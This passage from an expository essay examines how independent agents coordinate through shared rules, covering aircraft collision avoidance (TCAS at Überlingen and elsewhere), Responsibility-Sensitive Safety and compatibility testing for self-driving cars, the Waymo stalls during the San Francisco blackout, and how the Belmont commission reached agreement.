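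When two aircraft are at about the same altitude, the obvious ways to avoid a collision are for the first to climb and the second to descend, or the reverse. As in the corridor, a fixed rule would have to exclude one of these options, but the better option depends on which aircraft is higher. TCAS units therefore choose permitted sets that satisfy the product condition separately for each encounter, and they need to communicate only "up" or "down" to do so.

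Sometimes both units detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction before either has received a restriction. The unit whose transponder has the higher address, a unique number assigned to each aircraft, then reverses its choice. This settles the tie without negotiation, although the address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb. Messages can still get lost, so the units can't be certain of agreeing, as in the two generals problem. Repeating the restriction every second makes a failure less likely.

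According to the FAA, safety studies showed that TCAS II would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. TCAS II can only give pilots instructions, so this reduction depends on them responding in the way the software was designed for.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed near the town of Überlingen. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), which reconstructed the accident from flight recorders, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

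Two controllers in Zurich were responsible for this airspace. One was resting, which was against the official procedure but had been common practice for years. The other was working at two screens and trying to guide a delayed Airbus to another airport, whose controllers he couldn't reach because of a telephone fault. The visual warning that would have alerted him to the conflict was also unavailable. He had until 21:33:49 to order the Tupolev to descend in time to keep the required separation, but he gave the order a minute after that.

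| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both TCAS units give a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
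| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and probably expected to have to avoid it. They had just begun to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS issued a command to climb. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the command. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction ended the discussion, and the crew continued to descend.

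The Boeing's crew began descending within about two seconds of the advisory. They then followed a later TCAS advisory to descend faster, which brought them closer to the Tupolev's altitude. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The two TCAS units had chosen compatible directions, but the controller didn't know about their advisories. TCAS could send them to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated this function. The controller's radar display also updated only every 12 seconds, so at 21:35:12 the Boeing still appeared to be more or less level. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved, and turned back to the Airbus. Sharing slightly more information might have prevented the accident, because the controller would then have had a reason to withdraw his instruction.

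### Two orders of precedence

Each crew followed a recognised authority. The BFU found that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against their TCAS advisory, and listed this among the immediate causes. But it also found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. Another ICAO document let them use their best judgement in resolving a conflict.
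- The manufacturer described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow its advisories even if this meant departing from a controller's instructions.
- The Tupolev's manual treated correct execution of controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, and described the response to a "climb" advisory as a recommendation. Elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory.
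- The Boeing operator's manual told pilots never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory.

The Tupolev's crew also had little experience with TCAS. They had passed a course on it but had never practised with it in a simulator, and Russia didn't require it on domestic flights.

Either order of precedence would probably have kept these two aircraft apart if both crews had used it. The controller had given the Boeing no new instruction, so a crew that put him first would have stayed at 36,000 feet. The recorded altitudes suggest the following outcomes:

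| | Boeing puts TCAS first and descends | Boeing puts the controller first and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev puts TCAS first and climbs | safe | safe |
| Tupolev puts the controller first and descends | collision | safe |

The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had instead climbed as TCAS instructed, it would have been roughly 700 feet above a level Boeing, more than the 600 feet of separation that TCAS is designed to achieve at that altitude.

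The Tupolev crew's contradictory rules in effect permitted them to climb or descend, while the Boeing crew's rules permitted them only to descend. The permitted combinations therefore included both aircraft descending. To satisfy the product condition, the rules needed to prohibit the Tupolev from descending.

Russia's published right-of-way rules could have added another conflict. They tell a pilot on a collision course with another aircraft at the same altitude to descend if the other aircraft is seen on the left and climb if it is seen on the right. The Tupolev had the Boeing on its left and the Boeing had the Tupolev on its right, so the rules would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of the TCAS instructions. Following either the Russian rules or TCAS is safe if both aircraft follow the same one. German right-of-way rules applied over Überlingen, but the BFU concluded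 that they had no practical significance because neither crew could judge the other's path well enough in the dark.

Either order of precedence would probably have worked here, but there is a good reason to put TCAS first. It gives a resolution advisory only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have apparently failed, so the controller's instruction may be late or based on old information. The BFU also pointed out that the crew may not have time to consult the controller, and concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere follow its advisories.

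### The earlier near miss in Japan

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller's error put two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board and a DC-10, on a collision course. TCAS told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. Fullbrook (2002) reports that the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, while the 747's crew continued the descent the controller had cleared. Fullbrook puts the distance between the aircraft at 10 metres, though published figures vary. According to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, an evasive manoeuvre by the 747 prevented a collision but injured 100 people on board.

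The Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen accident. They asked ICAO to give TCAS advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, and the German investigators made a similar recommendation three months later. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*.

Under the FAA's 2011 booklet, pilots should follow an advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and they should never manoeuvre against it. They may decline to follow it if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear of it. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller may not give that aircraft contrary instructions. This last rule might not have helped at Überlingen, because the controller didn't hear the Boeing's report.

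Crews have made the same mistake under the newer rules. In June 2011, two aircraft nearly collided near Bern, according to a summary of a Swiss investigation posted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013). One crew followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Two decades after the Japanese near miss, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022) still named following the advisory as its most important lesson.

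### Software that allows for disobedience

The version of TCAS on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its advisories if circumstances changed. It might then have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. But according to the BFU, it could do so only under these conditions:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
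- The new directions would give more separation than the old ones, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots distrust the system. But because the two aircraft stayed at nearly the same altitude as they descended, the conditions were never met. Eight seconds before the collision, their altitudes still differed by less than 100 feet.

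The units also did not coordinate the strength of their advisories. The Boeing's unit called for a faster descent 14 seconds after its first advisory, while the Tupolev's unit called for a faster climb 28 seconds after its first. The BFU attributes this difference to each unit's use of its own predicted paths. The restriction that the units exchange ensures that their advisories are in opposite directions, but it doesn't make their predictions agree.

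Version 7.1, whose technical standard dates from June 2008, can reverse advisories in more cases. The FAA says the designers made this change in response to the Japanese and German cases. The new software detects when two aircraft are climbing or descending close together because one crew has ignored an advisory. The unit with the lower address can then reverse its own advisory and signal the other unit to do the same. To limit confusion, the units can make only one such reversal per encounter. The earlier software could already issue a stronger command, but that doesn't help if a crew keeps flying the wrong way.

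Version 7.1 also replaced the confusing instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off". The old instruction always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. Like the two robots with different meanings of "right", these pilots and the designers understood the same instruction differently.

### No commands close to the ground

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Skores reports in *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* that it was the deadliest commercial aviation accident in the United States in more than 20 years.

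The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the airliner's TCAS had worked as designed. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* explains that the aircraft was too low for resolution advisories. Under the FAA's specifications, TCAS suppresses "descend" advisories below 1,100 feet above the ground and all resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. Below those heights, a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft could bring an airliner too close to the ground.

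TCAS can still give traffic advisories at that height. But the NTSB (2026) noted in a presentation on the accident that, under FAA guidance the airline had adopted, pilots may not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone and should try to see the other aircraft. The guidance is sensible because a traffic advisory doesn't coordinate the two aircraft, so both might turn the same way.

Close to the ground, the crews therefore depended mainly on what they could see and hear. The tower controller never told the airliner's crew about the helicopter, and they couldn't hear its transmissions because the two crews were on different radio frequencies. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, another radio transmission blocked part of an instruction for the helicopter's crew to pass behind the airliner. The helicopter also had no integrated traffic alerting system.

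The helicopter's published route had a maximum altitude, but this rule also failed to keep the helicopter low enough. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the Army had not ensured that its pilots understood the possible errors in their altimeters. Pilots can exceed an altitude limit without knowing it if they rely on an altimeter that reads too low.

One of the investigators' remedies was to give pilots better information about nearby traffic. Many aircraft already broadcast their positions through ADS-B. According to General Aviation News (2026), the NTSB found that a collision avoidance system that received these broadcasts would have given the airliner's crew better information about the helicopter's position. Another system can announce the location of nearby traffic, such as an aircraft two miles away, higher, and descending. This information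 is especially useful where TCAS can't give pilots instructions.

### The successor, ACAS X

ACAS X is a family of systems intended to succeed TCAS II. Engineers wrote the decision rules of TCAS II by hand, whereas ACAS X uses tables that a computer calculates in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The family includes ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xr for helicopters. According to AVweb, the NTSB said in its final report of February 2026 that these two versions could have significantly reduced the risk of the Washington collision.

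ACAS Xr was still in development in January 2026. In a simulation described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), fitting a developmental version to the helicopter reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 50 per cent. The simulation didn't change the heights at which the airliner's TCAS suppresses its commands. The helicopter can avoid the airliner without the airliner having to manoeuvre close to the ground.

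The earlier safety studies, which credited TCAS II with a reduction of more than 90 per cent, estimated the benefit of introducing TCAS across many kinds of encounter. The NTSB's simulation tested the benefit of equipping a helicopter with ACAS Xr when the airliner already had TCAS but couldn't use all of its functions. Its result therefore doesn't show that ACAS Xr is less effective than TCAS II.

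## Self-driving cars from different makers and formal rules of the road

Self-driving cars lack the standardised equipment that airliners use to coordinate their escape manoeuvres. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) reports that as many as 26 companies have permits to test automated vehicles on public roads in California. Companies keep their designs confidential, and a single software update can change two million cars overnight. The cars must also share the road with human drivers.

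*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed that all self-driving cars should have the same duties, whatever software they run. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the duty of care, a principle of tort law that requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable, whereas RSS defines it through distances and accelerations. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

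Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because road tests take too long. They estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it roughly 30 billion miles, and repeat the test whenever it changed the planning software. A proof about the rules would not need repeating, because it covers any software that obeys them.

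With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to ensure that a car that follows the rules never causes a crash, and that no crashes happen if everyone follows them. The rules can't keep a car out of every crash, because a car with others on all sides on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from steering into it.

### The safe following distance

The simplest duty is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, but less sharply than the car in front. To stop in time, it must have kept a distance of at least

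$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car, and *v*_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during its response time.
- *b*_min is the least the rear car will brake after that.
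- *b*_max is the most the front car will brake.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term gives the distance the front car covers. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 4 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is

$$20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ m}$$

The rear car can calculate this without knowing the front car's destination or how its software works. But it needs a value for *b*_max, and it can't tell how hard another car can brake by looking at it. Suppose the rear car's maker assumes that cars brake at no more than 6 m/s². The last term rises to 33.3 m, so the rear car keeps a distance of only 48.2 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², this distance is 8.3 m too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

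Each car obeyed the rules as its maker understood them. The crash was possible because the front car was permitted to brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car was permitted to follow at 48.2 m, so the product condition did not hold. The cars can keep separate world models, but they must share some assumptions about the world, including how hard a car may brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values. A higher *b*_max covers more cars but requires longer gaps. If *b*_max were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and at 20 m/s it would need a gap of 81.5 m, or about four seconds' driving. Regulators could also set different values for human drivers, wet roads and ice, but cars would then have to agree on whether the road is wet.

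### Proper response

RSS calls a situation *dangerous* if the distance between two cars is less than the safe distance. On a single lane, the cars must then respond as follows:

1. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may accelerate by at most *a*.
2. After that, it must brake by at least *b*_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped.
3. If it has stopped, it must not set off again while the situation is dangerous.
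4. Throughout, the front car must not brake harder than *b*_max.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the rear car never hits the front car if both comply and neither reverses. The rear car may set off only when the distance is safe, so the situation starts out safe. A crash can't happen without the situation first becoming dangerous. At the moment it does, the gap is just long enough for the rear car to stop in time, even if the front car brakes at *b*_max. The proper response therefore either restores a safe distance or brings the rear car to a halt without a crash, after which it waits until the distance is safe. The same argument then applies the next time the situation becomes dangerous. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

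The rules also work in heavy traffic. A car calculates its duty towards each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. These limits can't contradict each other, because no duty forces a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate when another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

RSS adds a safe sideways distance for movement between lanes. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and they respond in the direction that became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side that drift toward each other must therefore stop drifting, but they don't have to brake. At junctions, some routes have priority, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues summarize as "right of way is given, not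 taken".

If another driver breaks the rules, a car must try to avoid a crash, but only with a manoeuvre that respects its duties to everyone else.

### Hidden cars, pedestrians and sensor errors

If a car had to allow for hidden cars approaching at any speed, it could never pull out of a side street where a tall building blocks its view. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden cars stay within a speed limit set for that place. In return, it must not emerge from behind an obstacle faster than other cars may assume. These limits are also values that all makers have to share.

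A harder case arises when one car follows another on a motorway and a stationary vehicle is hidden ahead of them. The lead car swerves at the last moment, and the follower hits the stationary vehicle. To rule this out, a follower travelling at 30 m/s and able to brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 m behind the lead car, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider too far for normal motorway driving. They let the follower assume that the lead car is keeping its own safe distance from whatever is ahead. If it isn't, the follower can crash despite complying with the rules, and the model doesn't clearly assign responsibility to anyone. The proof that no crashes happen holds only if *all* drivers comply.

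For pedestrians, RSS uses different parameters and priorities. If a person standing on a residential street takes half a second to respond and can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², they could move 50 cm before stopping, so cars must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the person. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 m, though the formula for stopping distance yields only about 5 m with the same parameters.

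On a fast road with a pavement, a driver may assume that pedestrians will stay on it. If one steps out too late for the driver to stop, the driver is not responsible. The rule determines who is to blame, but it doesn't protect a small child who doesn't know it.

Sensor errors undermine even the simplest duty, not hitting the car ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car can't be sure of avoiding a car it doesn't detect. Snow and rain also lengthen braking distances, so a car that overestimates its grip will follow too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent systems that can each detect any object. This helps if the systems fail at different times, but less if fog stops both from detecting an object.

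### How much caution is too much

With the example's parameters, RSS requires a gap of 56.5 m at 20 m/s, or about 2.8 seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard 1.5 seconds as too long for a motorway, so regulators would probably have to choose less cautious values. Much of the gap is needed only because the rear car may have weaker brakes than the front car. If the rear car were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², 26.3 m would be enough.

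Researchers disagree about whether to keep such margins. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which suits cars on public roads but not the search for difficult test situations, so it uses shorter distances based on physical limits. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting the movements of other vehicles, estimates limits on braking and acceleration from recorded traffic instead of using fixed values. This may make the limits more realistic, but if makers set following distances this way, those with different recordings could arrive at different values of *b*_max, and their cars could then collide as in the example.

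Wide safety margins slow traffic down, as speed limits do on a simulated grid, but they can also cause crashes. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), a self-driving car that brakes harder or earlier than the drivers around it expect may be hit from behind.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns responsibility in simulated conflicts by replaying the other vehicle's movements and replacing the tested car's response with that of a reference model. The main reference model brakes by degrees, and the paper describes this as closer to how people drive than a switch between "safe" and "unsafe". Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) serves only as an additional check.

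### A standard for assumptions

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard listing a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) includes, for example, the question of whether a car should allow for someone jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what is reasonably foreseeable from experience.

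IEEE's working group has since completed an amendment, 2846a-2025, and a guide to using the standard, 3321-2024. The guide covers how to find and validate values for the assumptions, which suggests that two makers can both follow the standard but use different values of *b*_max. The working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard and says the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

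*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that IEEE 2846 deals with what other road users may do, and adds a framework for what they may expect of the self-driving car. RSS needs both, because the rear car's assumption about *b*_max is safe only if the front car has a duty to respect it. Li and colleagues similarly point out that IEEE 2846 prescribes neither a test procedure nor the car's own behaviour, so two cars that conform to it may still be unsafe together.

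### Passing the same test

Regulators could instead test every new car against a reference car. Li and colleagues show that this is not enough, using a line of cars that travel at the same speed with equal gaps. Suppose the speed is 20 m/s, the gap is 20 m, and every car takes half a second to react. A reference car and two new models, A and B, have different brakes:

| Car | Braking (m/s²) | Distance while braking (m) | Total stopping distance (m) |
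|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| A | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 8 | 25 | 35 |

When the leader makes an emergency stop, the follower has the 20 m gap plus the leader's braking distance to stop. Behind the reference car, that is 53.3 m, which is enough for both A and B. The reference car can also stop safely behind either of them, so both models pass the test. Each would also be safe in a line of identical cars. But when A follows B, it has only 45 m and needs 50 m to stop, so it crashes.

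Li and colleagues call a car *future-proof* if it can join any group of cars without making the group unsafe, provided the cars in that group are safe with the reference cars and each other. In this setting, a future-proof car must brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car. It must also stop at least as quickly as the slowest-stopping reference car, unless it could safely follow a car that brakes as hard as possible. A and B both fail this stricter test.

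Adding reference cars makes more models future-proof, even though it makes the basic test harder to pass. If the regulator adds either A or B as a second reference car, that car is accepted and the other is excluded. The regulator therefore has to choose a convention for braking, just as with driving on the left or right. Each developer can then test its own car in private, without seeing anyone else's software.

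A second experiment by Li and colleagues, with simulated warehouse robots, shows that a maker learns little by testing its machines only against each other. The robots had 256 possible rules for when to give way. Only 38 worked when every robot used the same rule, and no more than five worked in any combination. Robots that yielded to the left inevitably collided with robots that yielded to the right.

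The braking model leaves out most of what makes traffic difficult, including lane changes and different speeds. Li and colleagues also leave open how a regulator should choose reference cars for more complex environments.

### Sharing what the cars see

Cars can also pool their sensor data by radio, which engineers call *cooperative perception*. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes two kinds of message. In one, a car reports its own position, speed and heading. In the other, it reports objects its sensors have detected, such as pedestrians and other vehicles.

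These messages can reveal hazards that no rule can. In the motorway example, the lead car could report the stationary vehicle, and the follower could brake before the lead car swerved. A car on the other side of the road could report a child behind a parked van. But the messages help only if a suitably equipped car or roadside sensor is in the right place.

Sharing data exposes cars to false information. An authorized sender can still report a false position or speed, or resend old data. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* presents a library of 76 configurable attacks, including false identities and vehicles that don't exist. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that changes the apparent positions of objects in the shared data, timing the changes to make the victim drive unsafely while evading anomaly detectors. The paper also proposes a defence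 that improves detection of such changes by checking individual objects.

A maker could limit the danger by having its cars respond to messages only by driving more cautiously. A false message then couldn't make a car ignore a pedestrian that its own sensors had detected. A false report of a pedestrian could still make the car brake, but cars following at the RSS distance could stop in time as long as the car in front braked no harder than *b*_max. The attacker could nevertheless bring traffic to a standstill.

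### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Robotaxis held up traffic in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 during a power cut, with no attack involved. The outage affected nearly one-third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its driverless cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

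Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each car stops and then takes its turn. Drivers can follow this rule without exchanging any data. It usually worked on the day described in Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), when the company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe and appropriate to proceed, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution. A car that mistook a working red light for a dark one could drive into cross traffic. The delay is short if only a few cars ask at once.

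During the power cut, cars sent far more requests than usual from about 5 p.m., and answers took longer to arrive. If, say, 100 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 80, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, even if each answer takes only seconds. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Congestion can also cause more cars to stop, and Waymo lists it among the reasons for that day's stoppages.

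Waiting was a cautious choice for each car, but together the waiting cars blocked the streets. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Particular cars might have had to move first, which is difficult to arrange if the cars and their remote assistants treat each vehicle as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software.

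Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It initially refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Its later filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total doesn't measure the cars' effect on traffic, because not all of these stops happened at dark signals.

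The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identify 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

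Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city found at least four in which they had moved self-driving cars. The city believes its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. It also says the effects of the stalled cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut.

Neither filing mentions a collision caused by the stalled cars. If "safe" means only that nobody crashes, the cars behaved safely, but that didn't help the patient waiting for the ambulance. To protect such patients, a designer has to include clear routes for emergency vehicles in the definition of safety. The cars also need a permitted way to proceed without waiting for a remote worker.

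Waymo responded by giving its cars more shared information. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which explains the dark lights to its cars and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests also alerts the company. At a later city hearing covered in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Waymo said it could send instructions directly to its cars during a widespread outage. Marking an area once can replace many separate requests, although a mistake in the marking could mislead many cars at once.

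Waymo has described this system only for its own fleet, and San Francisco expects several more companies to put driverless cars on its streets. The city has asked regulators to make every operator prepare an emergency plan and test it in joint exercises when public agencies request them. The requirements for the plan would increase with the size of the operator's fleet.

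## An ethics commission that agreed on cases and not on reasons

The robots, aircraft and cars in the earlier cases mostly had conflicting information about facts, such as where another machine was. People who have to agree on a rule may also disagree about why anyone should follow it. In 1974, the US Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research to recommend when scientists may experiment on people, including prisoners and young children. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest included lawyers and theologians.

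The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked with the Commission for several years and describes it in *Equity and Principles* (1982). Its members nearly always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, and never split into scientists and non-scientists, though many onlookers had expected endless quarrels.

According to Toulmin, the members could agree as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. For example, it is clearly acceptable for an adult who understands a harmless blood test to volunteer for it, and clearly wrong to force a prisoner to take a dangerous drug. The members could then ask which of these cases is more like that of a prisoner who volunteers for the blood test. When they did disagree, they knew exactly what they disagreed about.

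The members began to quarrel when they explained which principles justified their conclusions. Catholics gave Catholic principles and humanists gave humanist ones. Toulmin wrote that "they could not agree *why* they agreed about it". He noticed that they were surer of their conclusions than of the principles supposed to support them, so their confidence could hardly have come from the principles. He came to suspect that such principles mainly connect a person's moral judgements with the person's other beliefs.

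Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, later wrote *The Abuse of Casuistry* with Toulmin. The book is about casuistry, the method of reasoning from case to case, and holds that moral understanding lies chiefly in recognizing clear examples, such as acts of cruelty or kindness that even a small child can identify. Jonsen's support carries weight because he was on the commission, but he co-wrote the book with Toulmin, so his support isn't an independent check on Toulmin's memory.

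The commissioners had far more in common than robots that merely follow the same traffic law. They met monthly for nearly four years, discussed the same facts about the same kinds of research, and differed only in their deepest reasons. Their agreement meant that people of different faiths could support the same recommendations, but it didn't guarantee that the recommendations were right.

### The principles the Commission did share

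The Commission also published a statement of shared principles, *The Belmont Report* (1979), which is awkward for Toulmin's account. It names three principles and applies each to a practical requirement:

- **Respect for persons** requires researchers to obtain informed consent and to protect people who can't fully decide for themselves.
- **Beneficence** requires them to avoid harm and to weigh the risks of a study against its benefits.
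- **Justice** requires them to choose their subjects fairly.

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp writes that Congress had told the Commission to explore basic ethical principles, and that the Commission struggled with them from 1974 to 1978. He says the three principles gave it a general strategy for handling problems of research ethics. First Things' *A Matter of Principles?* goes further, treating the Commission as an early example of a method that starts with moral theories and derives principles, rules and finally judgements about cases. *Public Moral Discourse* notes that the Commission gave arguments for its recommendations.

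Karen Hanson, replying to Beauchamp, agrees that people who try to reason without principles may misunderstand what casuistry itself requires. To compare a prisoner with a free volunteer, the commissioners had to know that the freedom to refuse matters and that hair colour doesn't. They needed something like a principle to pick out the relevant similarities.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "principle" can refer to reasons at several levels. A Catholic may respect persons because they have souls, and a humanist because they can direct their own lives. Both can sign a report that requires respect for persons without explaining why. Toulmin is probably right that the members disagreed about the deepest reasons, but he leaves out how much they agreed on less fundamental principles, such as respect for persons.

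It is harder to tell whether the shared principles produced the recommendations. The *Belmont Report* says it attempts to summarise principles that the Commission identified during its deliberations, which fits Toulmin's view that the cases came first. But the members may have been using those principles all along without writing them down. The report also says that its principles can't always settle a problem beyond dispute. Respect for persons seems to require both letting prisoners volunteer for research and protecting them from the pressures of prison that may push them into it. A commissioner who accepted the principle still had to decide which consideration mattered more.

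### Agreeing on acts and agreeing on principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general theory of this kind of agreement. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls an agreement *incompletely theorized* if the people who accept it don't share a full chain of reasoning from a general theory to a concrete conclusion. He distinguishes three kinds:

| What people agree on | What they leave open | Example |
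|---|---|---|
| A general principle | What it requires in particular cases | People favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action |
| A mid-level principle | The theory behind it and its application | Government may restrict speech only if there is a clear and present danger |
| A particular outcome and a low-level rule | The theory behind them | The speed limit is 60 mph, and it applies to the defendant Jones |

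The Commission's recommendations resemble the speed limit, while its three principles are closer to the rule about speech. Sunstein is most interested in agreements on outcomes, because judges have to decide many cases quickly and keep working with colleagues who have different convictions. He advises judges to use no more theory than a case needs. If they disagree about an abstraction, Sunstein (1995) suggests in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that they move to something more particular.

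The philosopher John Rawls worked mainly in the opposite direction. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he describes an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice for their own reasons. Rawls distinguishes this from a truce, which each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Believers who support religious freedom on religious grounds can be expected to keep supporting it if they become the majority.

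Sunstein says that Rawls looks for agreement on abstractions among people who disagree on particulars, while he himself looks for agreement on cases among people who disagree on general principles. He doubts that citizens share as many abstract principles as Rawls hopes. But in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he argues that people need both kinds of agreement. They need to agree on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" to write a constitution, and on particular practices to live under it.

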